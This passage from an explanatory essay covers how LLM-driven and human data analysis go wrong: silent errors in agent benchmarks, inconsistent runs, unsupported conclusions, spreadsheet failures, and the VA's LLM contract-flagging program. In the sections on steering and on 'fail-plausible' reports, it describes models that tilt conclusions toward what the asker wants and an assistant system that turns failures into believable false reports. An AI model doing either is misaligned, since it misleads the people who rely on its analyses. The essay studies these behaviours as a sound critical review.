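RADAR reduced silent errors from 405 to 289 across the 1,054 tasks, and runs that delivered nothing from 84 to 24. Both main parts of the system contributed, since silent errors rose to 377 when the researchers switched off the checks and to 409 when they removed the initial exploration of the files.

The improvement was uneven. Transformation errors fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7% (roughly 120 tasks to 38), but errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% (roughly 171 tasks to 161). More than half of the remaining silent errors were errors of scope or selection.

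A bad transformation often leaves evidence in the data, but a wrong scope may leave none. In a bad transformation, two lists of five might become 25 rows, or twelve years might go into a join and eleven come out. But if a workbook covers 2025 and 2026 and the official wants 2026, a filter for 2025 uses a real value and returns real rows. A system could reject it only with information about which year the official meant, which may be in an email or not recorded at all. The council's averaging error would also get through, because both formulas use the right columns and return a plausible number of pounds, and none of the checks that Yan and colleagues describe would distinguish between them.

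Yan and colleagues ran every system in the audit on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the number and mix of silent errors could be quite different with another. They repeated the 104 KramaBench tasks on GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-4.1 mini, and RADAR again scored higher than its competitors, but they did not classify the errors in those runs. They also left runs that earned partial credit out of the audit, and those may also contain wrong figures.

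A zero doesn't always mean the agent was at fault, either. *OGDA* lists disputed official answers, including some that contradict the data, among the reasons for failure on KramaBench and another benchmark. Human experts scored 0.768 out of 1 on KramaBench, not far above RADAR's 0.723. But even if a quarter of the 405 cases were scored unfairly, about 300 silent errors would remain.

### When the same request gives different answers

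If a question leaves a choice open, an LLM may choose differently the next time somebody asks it. Cui and Alexander (2026) tested this in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, using twelve years of data on public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. They asked six models to combine the yearly files, identify people who were reappointed, and estimate whether departments that made more appointments also had a higher share of reappointments. The instructions resembled those a manager might give a junior analyst. The researchers ran the task 480 times, ten times for each combination of model, prompt style and setting.

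Runs with identical settings produced estimates that differed in size and even in direction. In most runs, as in the human analysis, the relationship was not statistically significant, but a few runs could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. Results still varied when the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, was set to zero.

The differences came mostly from how the data was prepared. Some runs left out files or read the years differently. Others differed in how they handled records with no department, which were only 1.5% of the total. Sorting also mattered, because the order of tied records could determine which one counted as a person's first appointment. Each model wrote its code without seeing the results, so an agent that could inspect its work might be more consistent.

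Agents that query company databases can also change their approach when a question is repeated. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026), one agent used different tables or interpreted the question differently on 41 of 50 questions. Some of these differences may not have changed the answer, since two approaches can produce the same figure. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), two runs on identical data reached different conclusions about 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model.

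AI analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions even after those with invalid methods are removed. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 runs on three datasets. Another AI system screened the runs for invalid methods, and a third failed. The rest still disagreed, even though the researchers had specified the quantity to estimate. They had deliberately varied the models and the framing of the request, so their results differed more than an office would see from repeating one prompt.

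Disagreement between analyses can come almost entirely from a single choice. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same ten years of trading records for a large American index fund and asked, among other questions, how trading volume had changed. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and 95% of the variation depended on whether the agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, this range was at most 0.25 points. Both measures are legitimate, and a person who knew why they were asking could have specified which one to use.

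Gao and Xiao then tried to narrow the differences between the agents' answers. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread. Showing every agent the five highest-rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because the agents imitated those reports. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a figure is right. If the council asked its question ten times and every run averaged the site rates, it would get £22.50 for contractor B each time.

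## How a correct figure becomes a conclusion the data do not support

Suppose the council's LLM avoids the mistakes described so far. It leaves out the subtotals, divides total cost by total hours, and gets £23.33 an hour for contractor A and £24.00 for contractor B. It then writes a summary for the committee:

> Contractor A is cheaper, at £23.33 an hour against £24.00 for B, because its staff work more efficiently. Moving B's sites to A would save about £6,700 a year. Both firms meet the council's standards, and total spending is £450,000, safely below the £500,000 limit.

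An official who recalculates every number here will find no mistake. But the sheet has no columns for quality or for how much anyone cleans in an hour, and it doesn't give the period the costs cover.

AI agents are now fairly reliable when someone else has already chosen the method. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex received the original data and code for 221 tasks from 54 published papers. It concludes that such agents are starting to run established analyses reliably, but leaves open whether they can choose suitable methods and reach correct conclusions themselves.

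### Sentences that go further than their figures

The word "because" in the council's summary turns a difference in price into a claim about its cause. Firm A may have easier buildings or pay lower wages. Its own rates were £20.00 at one site and £30.00 at the other. That £10.00 gap is much bigger than the 67 pence between the firms, so the building may matter more than the contractor.

The £6,700 saving is 67 pence multiplied by B's 10,000 hours. The multiplication is right, but the saving depends on A charging its average rate at buildings it has never cleaned. This generalises beyond the sample, which can also happen when some rows are incomplete. In *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* (Rosidi, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra gave an average delivery time of 2.6 days, measured from shipping. Rosidi wanted the time from the order, which was 6.09 days. However, 18 of the 40 orders had not left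 the warehouse, so both averages cover only the orders that had arrived. If the missing orders are slower, the average wait across all customers is longer than either figure.

Leaving out uncertainty can make a weak result look strong. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Claude Code for interesting patterns in a behavioural dataset of 100 people. Claude Code compared every pair of variables and reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month, which it described as a clear gradient. The correlation was only −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the two variables were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 2% of the time (p = 0.019).

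That 2% applies to a single test chosen in advance. Ten unrelated columns make 45 pairs, and on average about one of them would have a p-value of 0.019 or lower by chance. McShane, Gal and Duhachek use the word "dichotomania" for sorting results into "statistically significant" and not, which they describe as a common error among academic researchers. A summary that only calls the correlation "significant" omits how weak it is and how many pairs were searched.

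Sometimes the unsupported claim is already in the request. An official might ask why contractor B's costs have gone up when the spreadsheet has no earlier costs to compare. The right answer is that the data don't show whether costs rose. An LLM may instead offer plausible reasons, such as higher wages and inflation, for an increase that may not have happened.

### Which errors remain in stronger models

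Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, tested 15 models on scientific data analysis, mainly with artificial datasets for which they could compute the correct answers. They classified each failure by the first step that went wrong. Their five categories also fit the council's workbook:

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model misunderstands what the question covers | It compares sites instead of contractors |
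| Variable | It uses the wrong columns | It compares total costs and ignores the hours |
| Method | It chooses or applies the wrong calculation | It takes a plain average of the site rates |
| Relationship | It misjudges how things are connected | It reports that larger sites cost less per hour, which is true for A but not for B |
| Conclusion | It infers something the analysis does not support | It decides that A's staff are more efficient |

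The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 58.3% of the open-ended questions correctly. It scored 94.8% when it only had to describe the data, but 52.8% on questions about cause and effect and 34.5% on predictions.

Small models often chose the wrong columns. Stronger models chose the wrong scope or variable less often, so most of their remaining errors involved the method or the relationship. Conclusion errors were less common, peaking at 10.2% on questions about what a sample shows about the wider world. They are probably more common than this figure suggests, because an answer with both a wrong method and an exaggerated conclusion counted only as a method error.

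Newer models would probably score higher. But if the pattern holds, checking that an LLM used the right rows and columns will catch a shrinking share of its errors, and reviewers will need to spend more time on its method and wording.

### How models fill a gap

An LLM that lacks a piece of information can either guess or decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* measures how often models guess wrongly instead of declining, using factual questions from six fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that gave 60 wrong answers and declined 40 questions would have a rate of 60%, however many others it answered correctly. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer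 than a correct one. Newer models may guess less.

These questions test general knowledge rather than spreadsheet work, and a model that guesses at facts may guess less often when it has a file to work from. The rates are most relevant when a summary adds information from outside the file, such as a change in the minimum wage to explain a rise in cleaning costs.

A gap can also come from an unnoticed technical failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In four of the incidents, the system turned a failure or stray material into a believable but false report, which Wu calls "fail-plausible" behaviour.

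In one case, a malformed character caused some requests to fail, and the error messages ended up where summaries of the user's notes should have been. An LLM analyzing this material for themes described a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest. In another case, an LLM received a list of research papers relevant to the user's project and reported a software release that had never happened. A third false report came from ordinary backup code, which filled a weekly review with leftover headings when the LLM failed and recorded the LLM as the author.

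The council could have the same problem if the invoices for site 4 failed to load. A summary stating that no cleaning took place there would read like a finding, and an official might question B's bill because of it.

Wu's system had 4,286 automated tests, yet a person reading the output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures. That figure doesn't show that people are better than tests, because faults the tests caught early never became incidents. The study also covers only one system, described by the person who runs it. Claude helped to operate the system and draft the paper, and no independent reviewer checked the classification. The study shows how an error message can become a news story, but not how often this happens in other systems.

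### When the asker wants a particular answer

Analysts have always had room to choose a method that suits them. When 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave this task to Claude Code and Codex, running each agent 20 times with each of three prompts. The table shows how many runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis:

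| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Tells the agent that it believes immigration strongly reduces support | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Tells the agent to select the results closest to the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief made little difference, but the instruction to select results changed Claude Code's conclusion in most runs, even though its estimates hardly changed. Half of its conclusions under the neutral prompt cited a rule, set before the analysis, for what would count as support, compared with only two of the 20 under the selective prompt. In one run under the selective prompt, it concluded "support" because 16 of 18 effects were in the desired direction.

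Claude Code did what the prompt asked. But a reader who receives the conclusion without the prompt could be misled, because checking only the estimates would suggest that nothing had changed.

Bertran and colleagues also found that describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect, while encouraging the model to search for support had a large one. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with their most insistent prompt than with their most sceptical one. Screening the runs with an AI system narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The system rejected 57% of runs with the most insistent prompt, compared with 23% of those with a neutral one.

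Most officials wouldn't ask for selective results so openly, but they might write "I want to show that...". Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested this wording on artificial data about hospital prices after a merger. The data contained a real increase, averaging about 4% across all departments by the end of the period. They asked 14 models to determine the effect, to show that prices had risen, or to show that they hadn't. The test, which also used a version of the data about shops, produced 2,160 responses.

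GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models under the neutral prompt, but they reported much smaller effects when the prompt asked for no increase. Allen and Peterson suggest that the ability to identify several valid methods and infer a user's intentions may also make a model easier to steer.

This does not necessarily conflict with the steady estimates that Alizadeh and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues collected all the estimates an agent produced, while Allen and Peterson used the effect reported in the answer and counted "no effect" as zero. Some of the shift Allen and Peterson found may therefore have come from the written conclusion rather than the calculation.

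Analysts have the same freedom when an LLM labels rows of text and software counts the labels. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a person can often obtain a false statistical result by trying different models and prompts, even if all the models perform well. The paper recommends registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

However, an alternative analysis doesn't necessarily overturn the original. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) used AI agents to look for other ways to analyse the data behind published papers. Depending on the agent, 7.5% to 19.4% of the graded results scored at least 7 out of 9 for their consequences. Experts examined five cases from one agent. In two, the alternative seemed to change the conclusion but was probably less defensible than the original method.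 The other three led only to limited qualifications.

In the council's case, a manager who prefers contractor B could ask the LLM to show that B offers better value. Averaging the site rates gives £22.50 for B and £25.00 for A, and every cell used to calculate them is correct.

### Tracing a summary claim by claim

A reviewer can catch many of these problems by splitting a summary into separate claims and looking for the cells behind each one. For the council's summary, the result would be:

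| Claim | What the workbook contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A costs £23.33 an hour and B £24.00 | Costs in C5 and C8, hours in D5 and D8 | Supported |
| A's staff work more efficiently | Nothing about the amount of work done in an hour | Unsupported |
| Moving B's sites to A would save about £6,700 a year | B's hours and the difference in rates, but no quote from A for B's sites and no dates | Unsupported |
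| Both firms meet the council's standards | Nothing about quality | Unsupported |
| Spending is £450,000, below the £500,000 limit | Costs in C3, C4, C6 and C7 | Supported |
| Spending is "safely" below the limit | A gap of £50,000, but nothing about invoices still to come | Unsupported |

The reviewer can then delete the unsupported claims or ask for evidence. A corrected summary might read: "A charged 67 pence an hour less than B for the work on this sheet. We do not know why, or what A would charge at B's sites. Recorded spending is £450,000." This version is less persuasive, but the committee can see that it needs a quote from A before moving any work.

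An LLM can write the first draft of such a table. Wu's system made its LLMs tag each claim linking different subjects as either strong evidence or weak association. After Wu added this and other safeguards, the targeted kinds of fabrication fell by 53% to 92% in one job. But the model also writes the tags, so the reviewer still has to check the cells. When Rosidi asked the model to verify its own answers, in one review it corrected a row count but approved a conclusion that was backwards, and in another it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

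Tracing a figure back to the data doesn't show what the summary left out, such as the £30.00 an hour that A charged at site 2, the highest rate on the sheet. It also doesn't show whether somebody chose the figure because it suited them. The £22.50 for contractor B traces back to real costs and hours either way. To check for selection, the reviewer needs the exact prompt, which Bertran and colleagues want analysts to publish along with their code and data, and a list of the other calculations the LLM tried. Before asking the LLM, the council could also write down that it will judge which contractor is cheaper by total cost divided by total hours.

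## How one wrong figure reaches a decision

Even a simple question about the council's sheet takes a dozen or more steps. The LLM has to recognise two header rows, skip two subtotals, pick out four costs and four sets of hours, convert the unit, divide and compare. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that all n steps are right is then (1 − e)^n, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − e)^n. For 50 steps with a 1% error rate, that is 39.5%.

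| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 4% | 33.5% | 87.0% | 98.3% |

The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that the steps are independent and that nobody corrects errors along the way. In spreadsheets, errors are often not independent because people copy formulas. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which one mistake affected about ten cells on average. If a sheet has 50 formulas, each copied into ten cells, and each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 39.5%. Treating the 500 cells as independent would give 99.3%. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) largely avoids this problem by counting unique formulas instead of cells.

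An error in a file also doesn't always change the result. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited 25 working spreadsheets from five organisations and confirmed 117 errors with the people who had built them. They then corrected each error and recorded how much the correction changed the most important result that depended on it. For 47 of the errors, the result didn't change at all, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right number. Another 47 changed the result by less than 10%. Four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error was over $100 million.

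### How much error a decision can absorb

Whether a 10% error matters depends on the decision margin, which is how far a figure can move before the decision based on it changes. If somebody types 126 instead of 120 for the cost of site 1, contractor A's costs rise by £6,000. That is an increase of only 2.9%, but it removes A's advantage by raising its rate to £24.00 an hour, the same as B's. Losing 250 of A's 9,000 hours would have the same effect.

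The typing error does not change the council's other decision. It raises the total spending figure to £456,000, which is still well under the £500,000 limit because the margin without the error was £50,000, or 11% of the spending.

Averages absorb small errors by spreading them out. The extra £6,000 raises the average cost of the four sites by £1,500, and with 400 sites it would raise it by £15. (A large error is another matter, since one cost entered in pounds on a sheet in thousands would swamp the rest.)

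When a decision depends on a ranking, threshold or cut-off list, an error has no effect on the outcome until it exceeds the margin, and then it reverses the outcome. Suppose a council funds the ten charities with the highest scores, and the tenth has 71.2 points and the eleventh 71.1. Adding 0.2 points to the eleventh by mistake gives it the whole grant, even if the tenth charity's own score was correct.

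### How a figure loses its history

Most people who use a figure never see the spreadsheet it came from. The council's averaging mistake gave contractor B a rate of £22.50 an hour instead of £24.00. In the spreadsheet, anyone can click on the cell and see that the formula averages two site rates. The LLM's summary gives "an average of £22.50 an hour for B, against £25.00 for A", and the reader can no longer tell that the average ignores the hours at each site. An official puts "B: £22.50 an hour, 10% cheaper" on a slide. The briefing for councillors then recommends B as better value at £22.50.

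A year later, somebody gives an LLM that briefing and asks it to budget for moving all 19,000 hours to B. The LLM correctly multiplies the hours by the briefing's rate and gets £427,500. At B's actual rate the work would cost £456,000, so the budget is £28,500 short. The rate in the budget matches both the briefing and the slide, which looks like confirmation although the briefing and the slide both took it from the same cell.

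People lose track of where data came from even when they don't use AI. Powell and colleagues found that most of the spreadsheets they studied used undocumented data that nobody could practically check, and they thought even the original developers would have had difficulty checking it.

### The record of spreadsheets made by people

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews decades of research on human error. People make mistakes in roughly 1% to 5% of simple but non-trivial actions, such as writing a line of code or a formula. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people building spreadsheets alone got an average of 3.9% of cells wrong. Experience helps less than most people expect, and people improve little after about the first six months.

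Small rates like these add up. Panko also collected close inspections of 85 working spreadsheets, 94% of which contained errors. Commercial auditors did most of these inspections and spent several days on each. The figure depends on how thoroughly the auditors look. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), seven field audits found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but the most recent of them, which generally used better methods, found errors in at least 86%. *Correctness is not enough* points out that the samples may also be unrepresentative, because organisations may send auditors the spreadsheets they already distrust.

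Serious errors are much rarer. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two heads of spreadsheet-auditing practices independently gave Panko figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". Spreadsheets used for more important work are not necessarily better. One of the best that Powell and colleagues audited was a staff rota for a medical practice, while a financial firm was calculating tax liabilities in the billions with workbooks they describe as error-prone.

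### Growth and public debt

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which grouped 20 rich countries by their public debt between 1946 and 2009. It reported average growth of between 2.8% and 4.1% a year in the three groups with lower debt, but −0.1% where debt exceeded 90% of national income. In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) recalculated the −0.1% figure from Reinhart and Rogoff's working spreadsheet and got 2.2%.

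Most of the gap came from choices about the data, rather than from the famous formula error, which averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49 and so left out five countries. Reinhart and Rogoff left out some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They also averaged each country's growth, then took a plain average of the countries, as the LLM did with the council's sites. New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, therefore counted as much as Britain's 19 years.

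| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| All the data, every year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| With the wrong rows only | 1.9% |
| With the missing years only | 1.9% |
| With equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| With missing years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| With all three | 0.0% |
| With all three and a copying error | −0.1% |

Each problem alone lowers the average by 0.3 percentage points. The missing years and the weighting together lower it by 1.9 points, because leaving out New Zealand's good years has a far larger effect when its one bad year counts for an eighth of the average. The last 0.1 point came from copying New Zealand's −7.6% into a summary sheet as −7.9%.

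Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the row error but defended their weighting. Their defense has some merit, because 19 similar years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year elsewhere. Herndon and colleagues accept this point.

By then, the US House of Representatives had passed a budget plan by the Republican congressman Paul Ryan that cited the research as "conclusive empirical evidence" and used no other evidence on how high debt affects growth. Outsiders couldn't easily check the figure, because the spreadsheets on the economists' website didn't show which data series and years went into it. It is hard to know whether the right average would have changed any budget, as politicians who cited the paper may well have wanted to cut debt anyway.

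### England's missing COVID-19 cases

In early October 2020, Public Health England disclosed that 15,841 positive cases from the previous eight days were missing from the daily figures (*PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases*, 2020). The agency later confirmed that some files of test results had exceeded a maximum size (UKAuthority, *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting*). *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, an economic study of the episode, describes a spreadsheet that cut off records once it reached Excel's row limit.

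The people concerned had received their results as normal, but their cases reached the contact tracers late. The list determined whose contacts the tracers would call, so the missing rows did harm without anyone reading a wrong number and making a bad decision. Checking the remaining rows would not have revealed the error, because they were all correct.

The study estimated the damage by comparing parts of England that happened to lose more cases with parts that lost fewer. It associates the delay with more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 deaths. Although the records were certainly lost, the number of any resulting deaths is uncertain. Johns Hopkins' appraisal of the study, also titled *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, rates the evidence as strong but warns that the worst-affected areas may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical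 interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of British measures, rates the evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive, and its one natural experiment, on a failure of the tracing system, did not suggest a benefit from tracing.

### The Íslandsbanki share sale

In March 2022 the Icelandic state sold 22.5% of the bank Íslandsbanki at 117 krónur a share, for a total of 52.7 billion krónur. The bank kept the Icelandic investors' bids in an Excel workbook. According to Accounting Today's *Bungled Excel sheet hurts profits from Islandsbanki sale*, bad formatting in the spreadsheet caused Iceland to sell too cheaply.

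*Sala á hlut ríkisins í Íslandsbanka 22. mars 2022* (2022), a report by Ríkisendurskoðun, Iceland's national audit office, says that the workbook the auditors received had errors in 105 of its 303 entries. Some amounts used foreign punctuation and others were stored as text, so Excel left bids worth about 20 billion krónur out of its totals. Two investors also had a surplus bid each, which according to the bank inflated the totals by 15 billion krónur.

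However, the auditors had a version saved at 19:37 on the day of the sale. The bank says it fixed the formatting at 20:10, and the meeting that chose the price ended at 20:38. The state agency running the sale had given the auditors the early file, titled as the order book at the time of the pricing decision. The bank says it had sent the file to the agency under a different name. The bank had also added the file's chart of total demand two months after the sale, at the agency's request, using the uncorrected bids. A note under the chart warned that it left out some bids because nobody had checked and cleaned the data at that stage of the sale.

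Euromoney's *No, Iceland did not misprice a privatization because of an Excel snafu* concludes that the formatting couldn't have affected the price. That is probably right, especially as Ríkisendurskoðun, the national auditor, found that the price depended mainly on what foreign investors would pay. But the agency relied on the faulty file for months in its answers to the auditors and the financial regulator. The auditors took this as proof that the agency hadn't known the total demand when it set the price, which is a fair criticism. They thought underestimating demand might have cost the treasury money, although they considered the sale favourable overall.

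So the wrong figure was probably not used in the decision it is known for. It reached the auditors, the regulator and the newspapers because a file no longer had a record of when someone saved it and what it was for.

### What changes when an LLM does the analysis

None of these cases involved an LLM, though later ones in government have. With an LLM, the council's margin would still have been 67 pence an hour, and a formula could still be left off a slide. But an office using an LLM can produce more figures, and produce them faster. An analyst who spends two days on a comparison may notice that a total looks odd. If the comparison takes two minutes, the figure can reach a briefing before anyone has had time to question it.

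The model also generates an explanation with no extra effort from the user. Readers are less likely to ask where a number came from when it sits in a fluent paragraph than when it appears alone in a cell, because the paragraph seems to explain it already.

When an LLM does the analysis, the most important loss may be a human author who can explain it. Powell and colleagues raised 381 possible problems with the people who had built the 25 spreadsheets, and only 117 turned out to be errors. In their earlier audit, without access to the developers, they sometimes had to accept a suspicious formula because they couldn't be sure it was wrong. An official can ask an LLM why it left out a row, but the LLM will write a new explanation from the file and the conversation, which may be sensible but have nothing to do with the original choice.

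### Does an LLM make fewer mistakes than a person?

An LLM with a 2% error rate would be an improvement on an official with a 4% error rate, so listing the LLM's mistakes isn't enough to show that the council should avoid it. The few direct comparisons between LLMs and officials don't settle which makes fewer mistakes.

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Codex 5.2 on the task from a 2016 statistics competition. Each contestant had to write one program to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets, without seeing the data. The researchers gave the model the original instructions 20 times and compared its programs with those of PhD-level statisticians.

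Three of the 20 programs didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middle of the original field, and none matched the best human entries. Five were badly wrong. Two of these were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations on average, which anyone would notice. The smallest error among the five was about three standard deviations. Statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large, but a reader who saw only a figure in pounds could mistake the result for a normal one.

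The spread matters more here than the average, because an office usually asks the model once and can't tell whether it got one of the good runs. But the comparison set a high standard, because the model competed against specialists in their own field, and the official an LLM replaces may never have studied statistics.

Perrett and colleagues also quote a result that favours the LLM. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, ChatGPT 5.2 performed at or above the level of human workers 74.9% of the time. The test compares whole pieces of work and doesn't give an error rate for the LLM or the workers.

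Benchmark scores can make LLMs look worse than people simply because the units differ. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), the best model completed only 34.89% of business spreadsheet tasks correctly, while Panko's human error rate of 3.9% is for single cells. If a person gets 3.9% of cells wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of completing 25 linked formulas without a mistake is only 37%. The tasks are too different for this to show that people and the model perform equally well, but it does show why a rate per cell shouldn't be compared with a rate per task.

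Even if an LLM makes errors less often than an official, an office that uses it could end up with more wrong figures. For example, an official who produces ten analyses a month and gets 5% of them wrong will produce one wrong analysis every two months on average. If an LLM halves the error rate but the office runs 100 analyses a month because each takes so little work, it will get five wrong ones every two months.

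## Government and procurement: contracts, grants and commissioned reports

In February 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides healthcare and benefits to military veterans, had roughly 90,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working there for the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), thought nobody could review them by hand in that time. He wrote a program that used an LLM to flag contracts for possible cancellation. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, later obtained the program, its instructions to the LLM and the contracts it flagged.

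### How the contracts program worked

Lavingia started at the VA on 17 March 2025 and finished the first version the next day, using AI to help write the code. He was an experienced programmer but had never worked in healthcare or government. He then spent a week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them.

The program gave each contract to the LLM twice, first to extract the contract number, the total value and other details, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could do without. It produced a list with the munchable contracts, more than 2,000 of them, at the top.

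On both passes, the LLM received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take in more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. The first pages of these contracts contained little more than summary information, so the LLM often had to judge a service from text that barely described it.

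The first pass was also unnecessary for finding contract values, which were already in public databases such as USASpending. A contract can contain several dollar figures, and the LLM sometimes picked an irrelevant one or worked from an outdated version of the document. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

A control total would have exposed this error. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts come to $37.4 billion. Earlier that month, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non mission critical or duplicative contracts* had put the value of all 90,000 contracts at more than $67 billion, so about 1% of the contracts would have made up more than half of the total. A line of code that counts repeated values could also have exposed the error, because 1,100 different contracts are very unlikely to all have the same value.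 Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said VA staff later corrected them.

On the second pass, the LLM had to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and flag work that the VA's own staff could do. The instructions included little about how the VA's hospitals run, which contracts the law requires or what counts as "core" medical work. The LLM flagged several contracts for internet service as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", though a hospital can't treat patients for long without a network. It also flagged a core part of the VA's own purchasing system. It flagged another service as administrative support even though it had described that service as essential to accurate medical records and billing.

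For one contract, the LLM had marked every field "not found". Because it had no evidence of medical work, it treated the contract as one for administrative services and labelled it "munchable". The contract actually paid for maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, and the document described these lifts as critical safety devices. Ordinary code could have prevented this mistake by sending any contract with only empty fields to a person instead of asking the LLM for a verdict.

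Revisions to the instructions made things worse. ProPublica found that the only clarifications based on past errors dealt with contracts the LLM had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one passage probably came after a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. If people correct a classifier only when it flags too little, it will tend to flag more and more contracts, including ones it should leave alone.

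### What the human review caught

Lavingia told ProPublica that he handed the list to VA employees and that no contract was terminated "without human review". He added, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said contracting experts and senior staff examined each contract several times before a decision was made.

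ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list by June 2025. One maintained a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, another paid for the analysis of blood samples in a research project, and a third provided tools to measure and improve nursing care. These cancellations show that human reviewers didn't save every contract the LLM flagged, but they don't show that the LLM's verdict caused the cancellations. The VA had announced 585 cancellations before the program existed, and officials could have chosen some of the same contracts without it.

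Most of the flagged contracts appear to have survived. The LLM listed more than 2,000, and the VA's inspector general later counted 435 terminations, so over three-quarters of the list would have survived even if every terminated contract had been on it. The comparison is rough because the inspector general counted orders placed under a contract separately. It is hard to credit the reviewers for this, since many VA employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Some contracts may have survived because a reviewer spotted a mistake, and others because nobody acted on the list.

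The VA's earlier reviews, which didn't use Lavingia's program, show that a human check can achieve little. On 21 February 2025 officials received 1,049 contract actions to examine, clear with senior managers and report on in less than 11 hours, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). The VA had a sensible questionnaire that asked whether a contract provided direct care to veterans or needed skills the VA couldn't hire, but the deadline left little time to use it. Some offices didn't finish, and the director of one told the inspector general that VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. According to an internal email from the same period, staff had at most 255 characters to explain why the VA should keep a contract.

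A check did work four days later, after the VA's secretary, Doug Collins, announced nearly $2 billion in cancellations on social media. Within two hours, the acting head of the VA's health service had emailed senior officials about more than 100 cuts that could harm clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention, The Spokesman-Review reported. The VA then halted all the terminations in progress. Staff had objected to other cuts and been overruled, so the acting head's seniority probably mattered as much as his evidence.

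### From $120.9 billion to $1.1 billion

The VA also gave Congress badly wrong figures for the contracts it had cancelled. Its May 2025 list added up to $120.8 billion, according to *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025), and included contracts that had ended as early as 2021. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the inspector general to investigate.

The inspector general published the results in September 2026. The VA had terminated contracts worth about $1.1 billion, compared with the $120.9 billion it first reported, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*. The details are just as striking:

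| Item | What the VA reported | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| A contract for programme management support | $44.8 billion | About $85 million |
| Another single contract action | More than $21 billion | Just over $74 million |
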